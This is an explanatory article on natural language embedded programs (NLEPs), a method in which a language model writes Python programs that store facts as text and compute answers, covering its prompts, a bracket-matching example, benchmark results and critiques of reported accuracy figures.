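# Natural language embedded programs (NLEPs): a method by Yoon Kim and colleagues for language-model reasoning in Python

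## The problem, the proposal and its authors

A natural language embedded program (NLEP) is a complete Python program that a large language model writes to answer a question. The program stores the relevant facts as ordinary words, names and dates, computes on them, and prints the answer as a sentence. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* as a single framework for arithmetic, logic puzzles, factual questions and text classification. The ten authors came from MIT (including Yoon Kim), the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Peking University. Like other work from 2022 and 2023, their proposal addressed a weakness of language models at the time, which could often repeat a fact correctly but then get a simple calculation with it wrong.

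### Recalling a date and computing with it

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text that precedes it. That suits recall well and calculation less well. An example in MIT's *Technique improves the reasoning capabilities of large language models* (2024) concerns presidents: a model might recite the recent US presidents with their birthdays, yet fail when a user asks which presidents elected after 1950 were born on a Wednesday. (The answer is Jimmy Carter.)

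Carter's birthday, 1 October 1924, appears with his name in many documents, so a model gets plenty of practice at predicting it during training. The weekday appears much less often. A person could work it out by counting days from a date with a known weekday. 1 January 1900 was a Monday, and Carter was born 9,039 days later. Dividing 9,039 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so he was born on a Wednesday. Answering the full question requires doing this calculation for a dozen presidents and then choosing among them. A model that immediately replies with a name has written down none of the intermediate results.

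*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes a controlled experiment that isolated the gap between recalling facts and using them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Models that could name everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy still failed to judge whether the month was even-numbered after 25,000 practice questions, unless they had learned to write out the month first. When models compared two people on a ranked attribute with 100 possible values, accuracy stayed close to guessing even after 2.5 million practice questions. As late as May 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar failures in GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading models of the period.

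This result concerns only facts that a model holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it does not show that language models cannot reason. GPT-4 had difficulty operating on facts that were not yet written in the text, but did better when the question supplied them. For example, it could tell whether two small numbers had an even sum without writing the sum down. An NLEP lists its facts before it computes on them, so there is some reason to expect it to help even apart from making the arithmetic more accurate.

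### Reasoning in words

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. It can include demonstrations, which are solved examples that show the model what form the answer should take. Demonstrations affect only the current reply and do not change the model's parameters.

Demonstrations in prompts had usually paired a question with a bare answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the steps in between, written in ordinary sentences, which they called a chain of thought (CoT). The models then wrote out steps of their own. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the demonstration gave only an answer, but when the demonstration included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems,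 eight worked demonstrations raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from another Google model, LaMDA, that had ended in wrong answers. They judged 46% almost correct, apart from a small error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. A calculator could fix some of the small errors but could do little about misunderstanding or incoherence.

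### Reasoning in code

In chain of thought, the language model does both the planning and the calculation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) argued in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that language models were poorly suited to calculation because they made mistakes with large numbers, could not solve complicated equations, and were inefficient at expressing steps that repeated many times. They pointed out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

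Their alternative, program of thoughts (PoT), has the model write its reasoning as short code with meaningful variable names. An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, then does the computing. A language model can give different replies to the same question because it samples its text, whereas an interpreter nearly always returns the same result for the same code. The GitHub page for LangCode, the software that accompanies the NLEP paper, gives this difference as the reason for combining the two.

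Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) developed almost the same idea at the same time in *PAL*, calling it program-aided language models. Their opening example is to calculate how many loaves a bakery has left after baking 200, selling 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and getting 6 unsold loaves back from a shop.

Solved in words, the model's chain of thought added 93 and 39 to get 132, then wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. Solved in code, the reasoning looks like this (in a shortened version):

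```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
```

The interpreter prints 74, the correct answer, but the example slightly overstates the interpreter's contribution. The solution written in words calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 correctly. Its mistake was to subtract the returned loaves instead of adding them, and an interpreter would also have produced 62 if the code had subtracted them. The two solutions differ in their plans, both of which the model wrote.

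Better evidence for having an interpreter do the arithmetic comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They created GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. When Codex, an OpenAI model for code, used chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to below 25%. When it wrote code for an interpreter to run, accuracy fell from 72% to about 61%. They also compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, each pair having one with small numbers and one with large. In 16 pairs the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that the larger numbers mostly caused errors in calculation rather than in method.

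### What was missing, and the reversal

Zhang and colleagues saw two shortcomings in this work. Existing methods were "generally limited to narrow types of tasks", namely mathematics and symbolic puzzles, simple calls to outside services, and database queries. They also depended on task-specific prompts, whose examples come from the task being tested or imitate it. Gao and colleagues used a fixed prompt of three to six examples for each benchmark, and Chen and colleagues took four to eight from each dataset's training questions. A user with a new type of question would have to write new examples first. Zhang and colleagues wanted a task-general prompt, with one set of examples for many different tasks.

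The complaint is a fair description of the field, with some exceptions. Chen and colleagues also tested program of thoughts with an instruction and no demonstrations, and on five sets of mathematical word problems it beat the equivalent form of chain of thought by about 12 percentage points on average. So code did not strictly require examples for each task, at least in mathematics. Gao and colleagues went beyond arithmetic, and their 13 tasks included working out dates and keeping track of coloured objects in a row. One of their demonstrations is already a small example of storing language as data inside a program. It turns a list of household goods into a Python dictionary (a table of labels and values) that holds only the vegetables and their quantities, then adds up the quantities.

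It was less clear whether code could help with questions that depend mainly on facts or on the meaning of a text. Chen and colleagues conjectured that program of thoughts was "not the best option" for commonsense questions, and thought chain of thought covered a broader range. Zhang and colleagues set out to extend programs to these questions. They acknowledge that they did not get to a single prompt for all tasks, and used four sets of demonstrations across 16 tasks.

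Their main design decision was to make an NLEP a Python program with natural language inside it. The language appears as comments that mark the steps, as names and descriptions in the stored data, and as the template for the sentence that the program prints. Zhang and colleagues describe this as using "code as a scaffold". Toolformer, a system that Timo Schick and colleagues published in 2023, does the reverse and places calls to tools inside ordinary prose. In the middle of a sentence about loaves, such a model might write a call to a calculator, receive the number 68, and carry on with the sentence. Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast with a method called LLMs as tool makers (LATM), although it fits less well because LATM has a model write reusable functions of its own.

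When a tool call sits inside prose, the tool ensures only that one number is correct, and the model can still misuse that number in the next clause. In an NLEP, the interpreter carries out every step from the stored facts to the final sentence. For the question about presidents, the program would hold a dictionary of names, birthdays and terms of office, convert each birthday to a weekday with a standard Python library, keep the names that match and print them. This arrangement separates NLEPs from program of thoughts and program-aided language models, which also run code but, according to Zhang and colleagues, make less use of libraries, data structures and functions.

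The method does not check the facts it uses. The model fills in the dictionary from memory, and if a birthday is wrong, the interpreter will compute the weekday of the wrong date without raising an error. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the method was often more accurate than chain of thought and program of thoughts. They also valued it because it produces a program that a person can read.

### Authors and publication

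The three lead authors, Tianhua Zhang, Jiaxin Ge and Hongyin Luo, contributed equally. Zhang was a graduate student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Ge, an undergraduate at Peking University, did the work during a visit to MIT. Luo was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and the contact for the paper. The senior author was James Glass, who led MIT's Spoken Language Systems Group. The other six authors were Yung-Sung Chuang, Mingye Gao, Yuan Gong, Xixin Wu, Helen Meng and Kim, then an assistant professor in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science.

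Kim was a co-author, not the lead author. MIT's article names Kim among the authors, but every remark it quotes from the team is Luo's, including the comparison of an NLEP to a digital calculator and the hopes for AI that people can understand and trust. The only other person it quotes is Leonid Karlinsky of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, who was not an author, so the quotations are not evidence of what Kim thinks about the method. Kim was also the last-named author of *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 tasks. The models did consistently worse when the researchers altered the usual rules, for example by asking for addition in base 9.

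Luo submitted the NLEP paper to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 19 September 2023, and the authors revised it on 29 March 2024. It appeared in June 2024 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: NAACL 2024*, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the association's North American conference, held that year in Mexico City. MIT News covered the paper on 14 June 2024.

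The software dates from the same time as the first version of the paper. Luo (2023) released *LangCode*, a toolkit that lets a user type a question into a Python notebook, receive a generated program in the next cell and run it there. Luo created the public repository on 19 September 2023. A March 2025 index of the repository lists no changes after 22 September 2023, so the public code is about six months older than the revised paper.

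## How to write and run an NLEP

To use an NLEP, a user gives a language model a short instruction, two solved examples and a new question, then runs the program the model writes. Zhang and colleagues used this procedure for arithmetic, puzzles and factual questions. For text classification, they instead had the model write a single program for a whole dataset.

### The prompt

The one-sentence instruction is to write "a bug-free Python program" that produces the answer when it runs. Two demonstrations follow, each with a task, an input and a finished program. One task is to find the odd one out among Twitter, Instagram and Telegram. Its program stores a description of each service, and a function returns the service whose description appears only once. The other task is to find the median of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10. Its function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one, or the average of the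 middle two if the list has an even length.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write these two programs. They gave it each question with its correct answer and asked for a program that derives the answer from the question. Anyone who needs a demonstration for a new kind of task could do the same with a question whose answer they know.

The new question comes last, in the same layout, and the model continues from where the program should begin. The question does not have to resemble the demonstrations. With these two demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote programs that scheduled meetings, sorted words and tracked football players as they swapped positions. The demonstrations probably mainly show the model how to lay out a program, since they contain almost nothing about solving such problems.

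### The four parts of the program

An NLEP first imports any libraries it needs, such as Python's `datetime` library for a question about weekdays. It then defines the data for the problem and one or more functions that work on the data, and prints a sentence containing the result. For example, GPT-4 wrote an NLEP to count the United Nations secretaries-general who were not from Europe. The program has a dictionary of secretaries-general, a function that counts the non-Europeans, and a final line that prints a sentence with the answer, 5.

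Keeping the data separate from the functions makes a program easier to modify. For a word problem about a bakery order, GPT-4 put the name, quantity and price of each pastry in a list and wrote a separate function to add up the cost. A user can then change a price in the list without editing the function.

The order of the two middle parts varies. In the main prompt, both demonstrations define functions before data. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues used another prompt, in which they explicitly told the model to put functions first in reasoning tasks and data first in tasks that depend on knowledge. The program gives the same result either way, because both parts are defined before the last line uses them.

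The order may matter more while the model is writing, since a model writes from top to bottom and can use only the text so far. If the facts come first, the model can write a function to fit them, instead of having to choose a general method before it lists the details of the case. In the program about presidents' birthdays, the dictionary labels each date as `birth_date` or `term_start`, and the function below it looks up those labels.

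The prompt for open-ended questions also includes a rule against storing the final answer directly in a variable. Without it, a model could follow the four-part layout without computing anything, for example by writing `answer = "Jimmy Carter"` and printing it in a sentence.

### Where the natural language goes

An NLEP contains natural language in its comments, its stored data and the sentence it prints. The interpreter skips the comments, which are lines that begin with `#`, so they cannot change what a finished program does. They can still affect how the model writes the program, much as a short chain of thought would. For example, after writing a comment about defining a function to find the odd one out, the model is likely to write that function next.

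The program calculates only the values it inserts into the printed sentence, so the fixed wording around them can be wrong even when the result is right. The median demonstration, for example, prints that the numbers are already in ascending order. This is true of the list it uses, but the program never checks it. The program also adds "rd" to the position of the middle number, which gives "3rd" for a list of five numbers but would give "5rd" for a list of nine.

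### A bracket problem, line by line

One of the test tasks, called Dyck language, gives the beginning of a sequence of brackets and asks for the closing brackets that would complete it. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The program below is a simplified illustration of an NLEP for this task, not GPT-4's own code:

```python
# Step 1: Import libraries (none needed)

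# Step 2: Define a function that finds the missing brackets
def missing_brackets(sequence, pairs):
    stack = []
    for bracket in sequence:
        if bracket in pairs:
            stack.append(bracket)
        else:
            stack.pop()
    return "".join(pairs[b] for b in reversed(stack))

# Step 3: Define the data
pairs = {"(": ")", "[": "]", "{": "}", "<": ">"}
sequence = "{{}((<>)"

# Step 4: Print the answer as a sentence
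print(f"The missing brackets are {missing_brackets(sequence, pairs)}")
```

The dictionary `pairs` maps each opening bracket to its closing bracket, and `sequence` holds the input. The function reads the input one bracket at a time and keeps a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It adds each opening bracket to the stack with `append`. When it reaches a closing bracket, it removes the last opening bracket from the stack with `pop`, because that bracket now has its partner.

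| Bracket read | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | add | `{` |
| `{` | add | `{ {` |
| `}` | remove | `{` |
| `(` | add | `{ (` |
| `(` | add | `{ ( (` |
| `<` | add | `{ ( ( <` |
| `>` | remove | `{ ( (` |
| `)` | remove | `{ (` |

Two brackets are still open at the end. The function's last line goes through them in reverse, looks up the closing bracket for each and joins the results, which gives `)}`. The program then prints "The missing brackets are )}". The completed sequence is `{{}((<>))}`.

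### Crashes and retries

The program above would crash if the input had spaces between the brackets. It would treat each space as a closing bracket and remove an item from the stack, so the stack would be empty by the time the program reached the first real closing bracket. Leaving out `reversed` would be harder to notice, because the program would run normally but print `})`, which is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues retried only when a program crashed, asking the model for up to three more programs. They normally used a temperature of 0, where temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At that setting a model tends to produce the same program again, so they raised it to 0.4 for the retries. They did not show the model the error message, and left that for future work.

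A retry depends only on whether the code runs, so the procedure does not use the correct answers and would work equally well for a user who does not know them.

Zhang and colleagues used retries on some benchmarks and not others. In the Chinese Remainder Theorem benchmark, the task is to find a number from the remainders it leaves after several divisions. GPT-4's first program failed to run on 37 of the 250 problems, and retries reduced the failures to 6. In a meeting-scheduling task, retries reduced the failures from 43 out of 250 to none. Accuracy rose on both tasks. They did not use retries for the bracket task, where 10 of GPT-4's 250 programs failed.

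An NLEP outputs a sentence, such as "At the end of the match, Gertrude is playing striker", while the benchmark's answer is the single word "striker". To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules to extract the answer from the sentence. Ordinary users don't need these rules because they can read the answer in the sentence.

### Choosing a prompt

Each of the four prompts served a different group of tasks:

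| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Odd one out; median | Six mathematical and symbolic tasks, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts |
| Longest word; median | Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24 |
| Causes of the Great Depression; odd one out; surface area of a cube | TruthfulQA and VicunaQA, which need free-form answers |
| Decision tree for movie reviews | Six text classification tasks |

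Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "not fully task-agnostic in the strictest sense". As the table shows, a user has to know what kind of question they have before picking a prompt. The count of four is also slightly low, because one of the six classification tasks needed a different demonstration from the other five. Even so, the main prompt covers seven quite different tasks.

The Game of 24 prompt is the least general of the four, since it is used for only one task. Zhang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out example with one about rearranging the letters of "the", "had", "not" and "been" into the longest possible word, to draw out stronger reasoning. The example program could not run in practice, because it begins by listing all of the more than six billion orderings of the 13 letters, and then opens a file of English words that the user may not have. It could still be useful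 as a demonstration, because it shows the model how to search through every ordering, which also works well on the Game of 24.

The example about the Great Depression encourages longer answers. Its program stores five causes with an explanation of each and prints them in a numbered list. It defines no functions, so the interpreter does little more than arrange text the model has already written.

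### Decision trees for classifying text

Ordinary Python code can search a movie review for particular words, but it cannot determine whether the review as a whole is favourable. So for classification, Zhang and colleagues added an entailment classifier, a small neural model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They tried RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the classifier.

GPT-4 writes a decision tree for the classifier to use. Each branching point, or node, has a simple statement about the text, and the classifier's yes or no determines the next node. The path ends at a label such as "positive". GPT-4 receives only a description of the task and its labels, and it writes the tree once per dataset. The classifier then uses the tree to label every text, about 16,700 in the largest dataset.

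The prompt includes a ready-made function that calls the classifier. It joins the node's statement to the text being classified and returns "yes" if the classifier scores entailment higher than contradiction. It cuts the combined text off at 128 tokens, so the end of a long review doesn't affect the label.

The demonstration is a tree that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand for SST2, a dataset of short extracts from movie reviews:

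| Node | Statement | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This movie is interesting | go to 2 | go to 4 |
| 2 | The movie has a good script | positive | go to 3 |
| 3 | The characters are awesome | positive | negative |
| 4 | This movie is wise | positive | negative |

One review in the prompt reads "contains no wit, only labored gags". The classifier would probably answer no at node 1, which leads to node 4. If it also answers no there, the review is correctly labeled negative. The review does not directly address whether the movie is wise, but the function must return yes or no. A review that praised an interesting movie's characters but complained about its script would go through nodes 1, 2 and 3 and be labeled positive.

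Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's trees with trees by GPT-3.5 and by a human expert, who also worked from the movie-review example. They also tested the classifiers without a tree, using a method that Ge, Luo, Kim and Glass had published earlier in 2023. The scores are percentages, and the number of possible labels is in brackets:

| Classifier | Tree | Average | CoLA (2) | Emotion (6) | Amazon (5) | Hate speech (2) | Social bias (3) |
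|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | none | 53.83 | 65.87 | 49.20 | 33.31 | 67.78 | 52.99 |
| RoBERTa | human | 48.27 | 69.03 | 22.20 | 26.88 | 64.85 | 58.37 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 | 46.17 | 56.66 | 35.10 | 33.46 | 67.36 | 38.25 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 57.65 | 68.94 | 54.50 | 38.88 | 70.92 | 55.95 |
| DeBERTa | none | 53.86 | 53.50 | 51.93 | 37.01 | 67.78 | 59.08 |
| DeBERTa | human | 52.31 | 69.22 | 32.15 | 33.00 | 72.18 | 55.02 |
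| DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | 49.52 | 49.66 | 39.00 | 36.18 | 70.29 | 52.49 |
| DeBERTa | GPT-4 | 58.74 | 68.36 | 55.40 | 40.20 | 70.08 | 59.68 |
| none | none | 46.54 | 69.13 | 40.55 | 25.76 | 59.62 | 37.63 |

GPT-4's trees have the best average with both classifiers, about 4 to 5 points above using no tree. (The RoBERTa average of 57.65 comes from Zhang and colleagues, but the five scores beside it average 57.84.) GPT-3.5's trees have a lower average than using no tree, so a tree helps only if the model that writes it is good enough.

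GPT-4's lead over the human expert comes almost entirely from two datasets: emotion, with six labels, and Amazon reviews, with five. On the other three, the average scores of the human's trees and GPT-4's differ by no more than 1.2 points. The results support the claim that GPT-4 can write a usable tree from a task description. They are weaker evidence that it writes better trees than people do, because the comparison uses only one expert, who worked from an example with only two labels.

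The bottom row of the table shows programs that run without a neural model. GPT wrote these from the main two-example prompt, and they can label a whole validation set in about two seconds on an ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues point out that the programs' score of 69.13% on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, matches the best of the other methods. However, 721 of the 1,043 sentences in CoLA's validation set are acceptable, so a program that labelled every sentence acceptable would also score 69.13%. The CoLA scores of the human's and GPT-4's trees are close to this figure too, so these scores give little evidence of how well any of the methods recognise bad grammar.

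The handwritten tree for SST2 was already the demonstration, so Zhang and colleagues needed a different one for that task. They showed GPT-4 a tree it had generated for CoLA and asked it to write a new SST2 tree modeled on it. With RoBERTa, the new tree scored 87.36%, compared with 83.03% for the handwritten one. A program with no neural model scored 66.17%.

The automatic tree's score with DeBERTa is uncertain because the two arXiv versions of the paper give different figures. The first version gives 83.49%, about half a point below the handwritten tree's 84.06%, and the revised version gives 93.49%, more than nine points above it. Only one digit differs, which suggests a typing error in one version, although the change could also be a correction. The lower figure fits better with the first version's description of the two kinds of tree as having "comparable outcomes".

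## How accurate the method was, and why

With GPT-4, NLEPs solved an average of 91.6% of problems across six mathematics and symbolic tasks, compared with 83.9% for program of thoughts and 57.2% for chain of thought. On factual questions they were about as accurate as answers written in words, and with weaker models they were sometimes much worse. Later research suggests that the Python interpreter accounts for most of the gain over chain of thought. The interpreter cannot explain the lead over program of thoughts, which also uses one.

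### Six mathematics and symbolic tasks

Three of the six tasks are bracket problems (Dyck language), Chinese Remainder Theorem problems and the large-number word problems of GSM-Hard. The other three are tracking seven people through a series of swaps, sorting words alphabetically and finding a meeting time that suits everyone. GSM-Hard has 1,319 problems and the other tasks have 250 each.

Zhang and colleagues gave all three methods the same two examples, the odd one out and the median. They wrote the solutions as NLEPs, as shorter code for program of thoughts (PoT), or in words for chain of thought (CoT). For comparison, they included results with task-specific prompts and with LATM, in which a model uses solved problems from a task to write a reusable function for it. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

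| Task | NLEP | PoT | CoT | PoT, task-specific | CoT, task-specific | LATM, task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 100.0 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dyck language | 91.6 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 60.8 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Word sorting | 99.6 | 99.6 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Chinese Remainder Theorem | 97.2 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Scheduling meeting | 93.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 75.2 | 55.6 | 100.0 |
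| GSM-Hard | 67.7 | 69.3 | 54.9 | 74.1 | 57.4 | – |
| Average | 91.6 | 83.9 | 57.2 | 85.0 | 61.3 | 97.3 |

Chain of thought solved none of the remainder problems, probably because they require testing many candidates or multiplying large numbers. A short Python loop can do either easily.

LATM's average covers only five tasks, since no single function could solve all the varied word problems in GSM-Hard. On the same five, NLEPs averaged 96.3%, one point lower. LATM used ten solved problems per task to write and check a function, which it then reused. GPT-4 wrote a new NLEP for every problem, with no examples from the task, so a one-point gap is a good result.

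Examples from the task did not always improve accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues treated task-specific prompts as an upper bound. Program of thoughts did better with general examples than with task-specific ones on brackets and scheduling. Chain of thought also did better with general examples on scheduling, scoring 82.8% compared with 55.6% for task-specific ones. The 55.6% comes from the LATM paper, as do three of the other task-specific chain-of-thought scores, so differences between the two experiments may explain part of the gap.

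GSM-Hard is the only task on which NLEPs scored below program of thoughts, and some of its questions make little sense. In one, Claire makes a 6,022,727-egg omelet every morning, and the model must work out how many dozen eggs she will eat in four weeks. The expected answer is 14,053,029.667, so GPT-4's NLEP was marked wrong for rounding down to a whole number of dozens.

Zhang and colleagues tested the differences in accuracy between NLEPs and program of thoughts by repeatedly resampling the problems. NLEPs had a statistically significant lead on brackets, remainders and scheduling. The two methods tied on word sorting, and the differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance.

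### How much the retries helped

Two of the three significant leads are on tasks where Zhang and colleagues allowed retries after a crash. They gave program of thoughts the same chance, but NLEPs had more to gain:

| Task | Method | Crashes before retries | Score before retries | Score after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Remainder Theorem | NLEP | 37 | 85.2 | 97.2 |
| Chinese Remainder Theorem | PoT | 32 | 76.4 | 84.4 |
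| Scheduling meeting | NLEP | 43 | 77.6 | 93.2 |
| Scheduling meeting | PoT | 3 | 84.4 | 85.2 |

Without retries, the average NLEP lead across the six tasks falls from 7.7 points to 4.5, and program of thoughts leads on scheduling by almost seven points.

The crash counts also show that the NLEPs for scheduling were better than their first score suggests. Of the 207 NLEPs that ran the first time, 194 (94%) gave the right answer, compared with 211 of 247 (85%) for program of thoughts, which crashed less often. Retries do not depend on knowing the right answer, so the scores after them are a reasonable guide to how well the method works in practice, though they require some extra calls to the model.

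### Game of 24

A Game of 24 puzzle has at most 7,680 ways to order the four numbers, place the brackets and choose between adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, so a computer can try them all almost instantly.

NLEPs solved 66 of 100 puzzles and program of thoughts solved 52. Chain of thought solved 4, even with examples from the game. Zhang and colleagues also cite results for tree of thoughts, a method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. In this method, the model proposes several partial solutions, judges which look promising and continues from those. Tree of thoughts solved 45% of puzzles when it kept one partial solution at each step and 74% when it kept five, but it needs many more calls to the model than an NLEP.

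A correct search program would solve every puzzle, so GPT-4 failed to write one about a third of the time. Someone with many puzzles could keep a program that works and change the numbers for each one. MIT's article recommends this kind of reuse for similar questions.

### Factual and open-ended questions

StrategyQA's yes/no questions rely more on recalling facts than on calculation. On the 229 questions that Zhang and colleagues used, the scores were:

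| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT, task-specific | 81.7 | 71.6 |
| CoT | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| PoT | 68.6 | 50.2 |
| NLEP | 81.2 | 61.1 |

With GPT-4, NLEPs answered about six more questions correctly than chain of thought with general examples, and about 29 more than program of thoughts. The scoring was somewhat lenient toward failed programs, since any output without the word "yes" counted as a no.

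One question was whether a rapper with a real name similar to Lil Wayne's has won more than four times as many Grammy awards. In its NLEP, GPT-4 listed 5 awards for Lil Wayne and 23 for Jay-Z, who share the surname Carter, and the program answered yes. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model chose Lil Twist, who had no awards, and answered no. The answers differed because the model picked a different rapper, and the interpreter only had to check that 23 is greater than 20.

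TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues judged the answers with a version of GPT-3 trained for the task. It rated 75.8% of GPT-4's NLEP answers and 76.0% of its ordinary answers as true. It rated slightly more of the NLEP answers as both true and informative, 75.4% against 73.6%.

GPT-4 itself judged the answers to VicunaQA, a set of 80 open-ended requests. When asked to consider the level of detail, it gave GPT-4's NLEP answers a total score 93% as high as that of the ordinary answers. Without that instruction, the figure was 105%. Only about a quarter of the NLEP answers were longer than the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the programs that models learn from rarely contain long passages of prose. The method is therefore a poor choice for a detailed essay, though its shorter answers may be just as good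 in other ways.

### Weaker models

The results depend heavily on how well the model can program. NLEPs solved 91.6% of the bracket problems with GPT-4 but only 7.2% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it wrote code for an interpreter to run than when it used chain of thought, which solved 38.0%. Program of thoughts, which also uses code, solved 4.0% with GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's share of true answers on TruthfulQA also fell, from 68.9% to 61.7%, when it wrote NLEPs. On StrategyQA, it scored seven points lower with NLEPs than with chain of thought when given the same two examples.

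NLEPs still had a higher average than program of thoughts with every model that Zhang and colleagues tested on both. The averages below cover the five mathematics and symbolic tasks other than GSM-Hard, and the GPT figures include retries:

| Model | PoT | NLEP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 72.6 |
| Claude 2 | 55.5 | 68.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.5 | 31.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24.8 | 33.5 |

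CodeLlama is a family of models that Meta trained for programming, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The larger model scored 8.8% on scheduling, against 24.8% for the smaller one, because it called `overlaps`, a function that Python's time objects don't have. Those calls caused 113 of its 125 crashes. The smaller model usually wrote code to compare the times directly and crashed only three times.

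CodeLlama 7B averaged 64.2% using program of thoughts with examples from each task, nearly twice its average using NLEPs with general examples. With GPT-4, NLEPs scored higher than program of thoughts with task-specific examples, so a strong model seems to need much less help with an unfamiliar task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained CodeLlama 7B further on NLEP-style programs, none of which came from the test tasks. With no demonstrations in its prompt, the fine-tuned model averaged 43.7%, ten points more than the original model did with two demonstrations. Its score on tracking shuffled objects rose from 30.0% to 84.4%, above the 74.4% that GPT-3.5 scored with NLEPs, but its score on remainders fell from 18.8% to zero. Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent model trained on ordinary programs, so the improvement may have come from extra training on code rather than from the NLEP format.

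### The accuracy figures in MIT's article

MIT's article says that NLEPs achieved "greater than 90 percent accuracy" with GPT-4 on symbolic reasoning, instruction following and text classification. The six mathematics and symbolic tasks did average 91.6%, and five of them individually exceeded 90%. But the score was 66% on the Game of 24, which the article gives as an example, and GPT-4's decision trees for text classification averaged 58% to 59%. For instruction following, the closest figure is the 93% from VicunaQA, which compares two sets of ratings and does not measure accuracy.

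The article also says that NLEPs were 30% more accurate than task-specific prompting. Among the averages, this matches only the comparison with chain of thought, which scored 61.3% to NLEPs' 91.6%, a gap of 30.3 percentage points. NLEPs led task-specific program of thoughts by about 6.5 points and were slightly behind LATM. The claim could easily be misread as applying to every kind of task-specific prompt.

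A third claim is that NLEPs can help small models without retraining. The comparison with program of thoughts supports this, but a weaker model can do better by answering in words, as GPT-3.5's results show. The article does warn that the technique works less well with smaller models.

### What the interpreter explains

With an NLEP, unlike a chain of thought, the model writes code instead of prose, and an interpreter runs it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two differences in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They tested six models on 40 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning, under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned in words. In the second, it wrote a program and worked out what the program would return. In the third, Python ran the same program.

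| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.2% |
| Code, simulated by the model | 17.4% |
| The same code, run by Python | 48.8% |

Writing code made almost no difference to accuracy until Python ran it. In 33.1% of cases, running the program in Python gave the right answer where the model's own simulation of it gave a wrong one. The reverse happened in only 1.6%. Running the code helped most on a group of hard optimisation problems, where it raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%.

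The margin was smaller for GPT-5.4, a stronger model. It scored 42.6% when it reasoned in words, 41.4% when it simulated the code and 54.0% when Python ran the code. Tong and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but its scores are hard to compare because two of the three cover fewer than half of the 350 problems.

Given these results, the interpreter probably caused most of the NLEP lead over chain of thought on tasks such as finding remainders. The results also fit the small lead on StrategyQA, where there was little to compute. However, Tong and colleagues did not test NLEPs, and all their problems had answers that a program could calculate.

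### What it does not explain

NLEPs' lead over program of thoughts must come from the programs themselves. Zhang and colleagues made their program-of-thoughts prompt by cutting down the two NLEP demonstrations. They removed the comments, functions and explanatory sentences all at once. In the odd-one-out example, they also replaced the descriptions of the three services with lists that already grouped Twitter with Instagram and put Telegram on its own.

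Any of these changes could have affected accuracy. One comment in the NLEP demonstrations contains an instruction to define functions that "generally solve this type of problem". This may have encouraged GPT-4 to write, for instance, a general method for matching brackets instead of code for one particular sequence. The functions themselves could have had the same effect. The descriptions may have helped on StrategyQA by prompting the model to write down more facts.

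In the Game of 24, one of the two examples in the program-of-thoughts prompt kept the function, yet NLEPs still solved more puzzles before retries, 63 to 52. This suggests that functions do not fully explain NLEPs' advantage, although a gap of 11 puzzles is weak evidence. A better test would remove one feature at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study variations in the prompts extensively.

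### From single programs to repeated use of code

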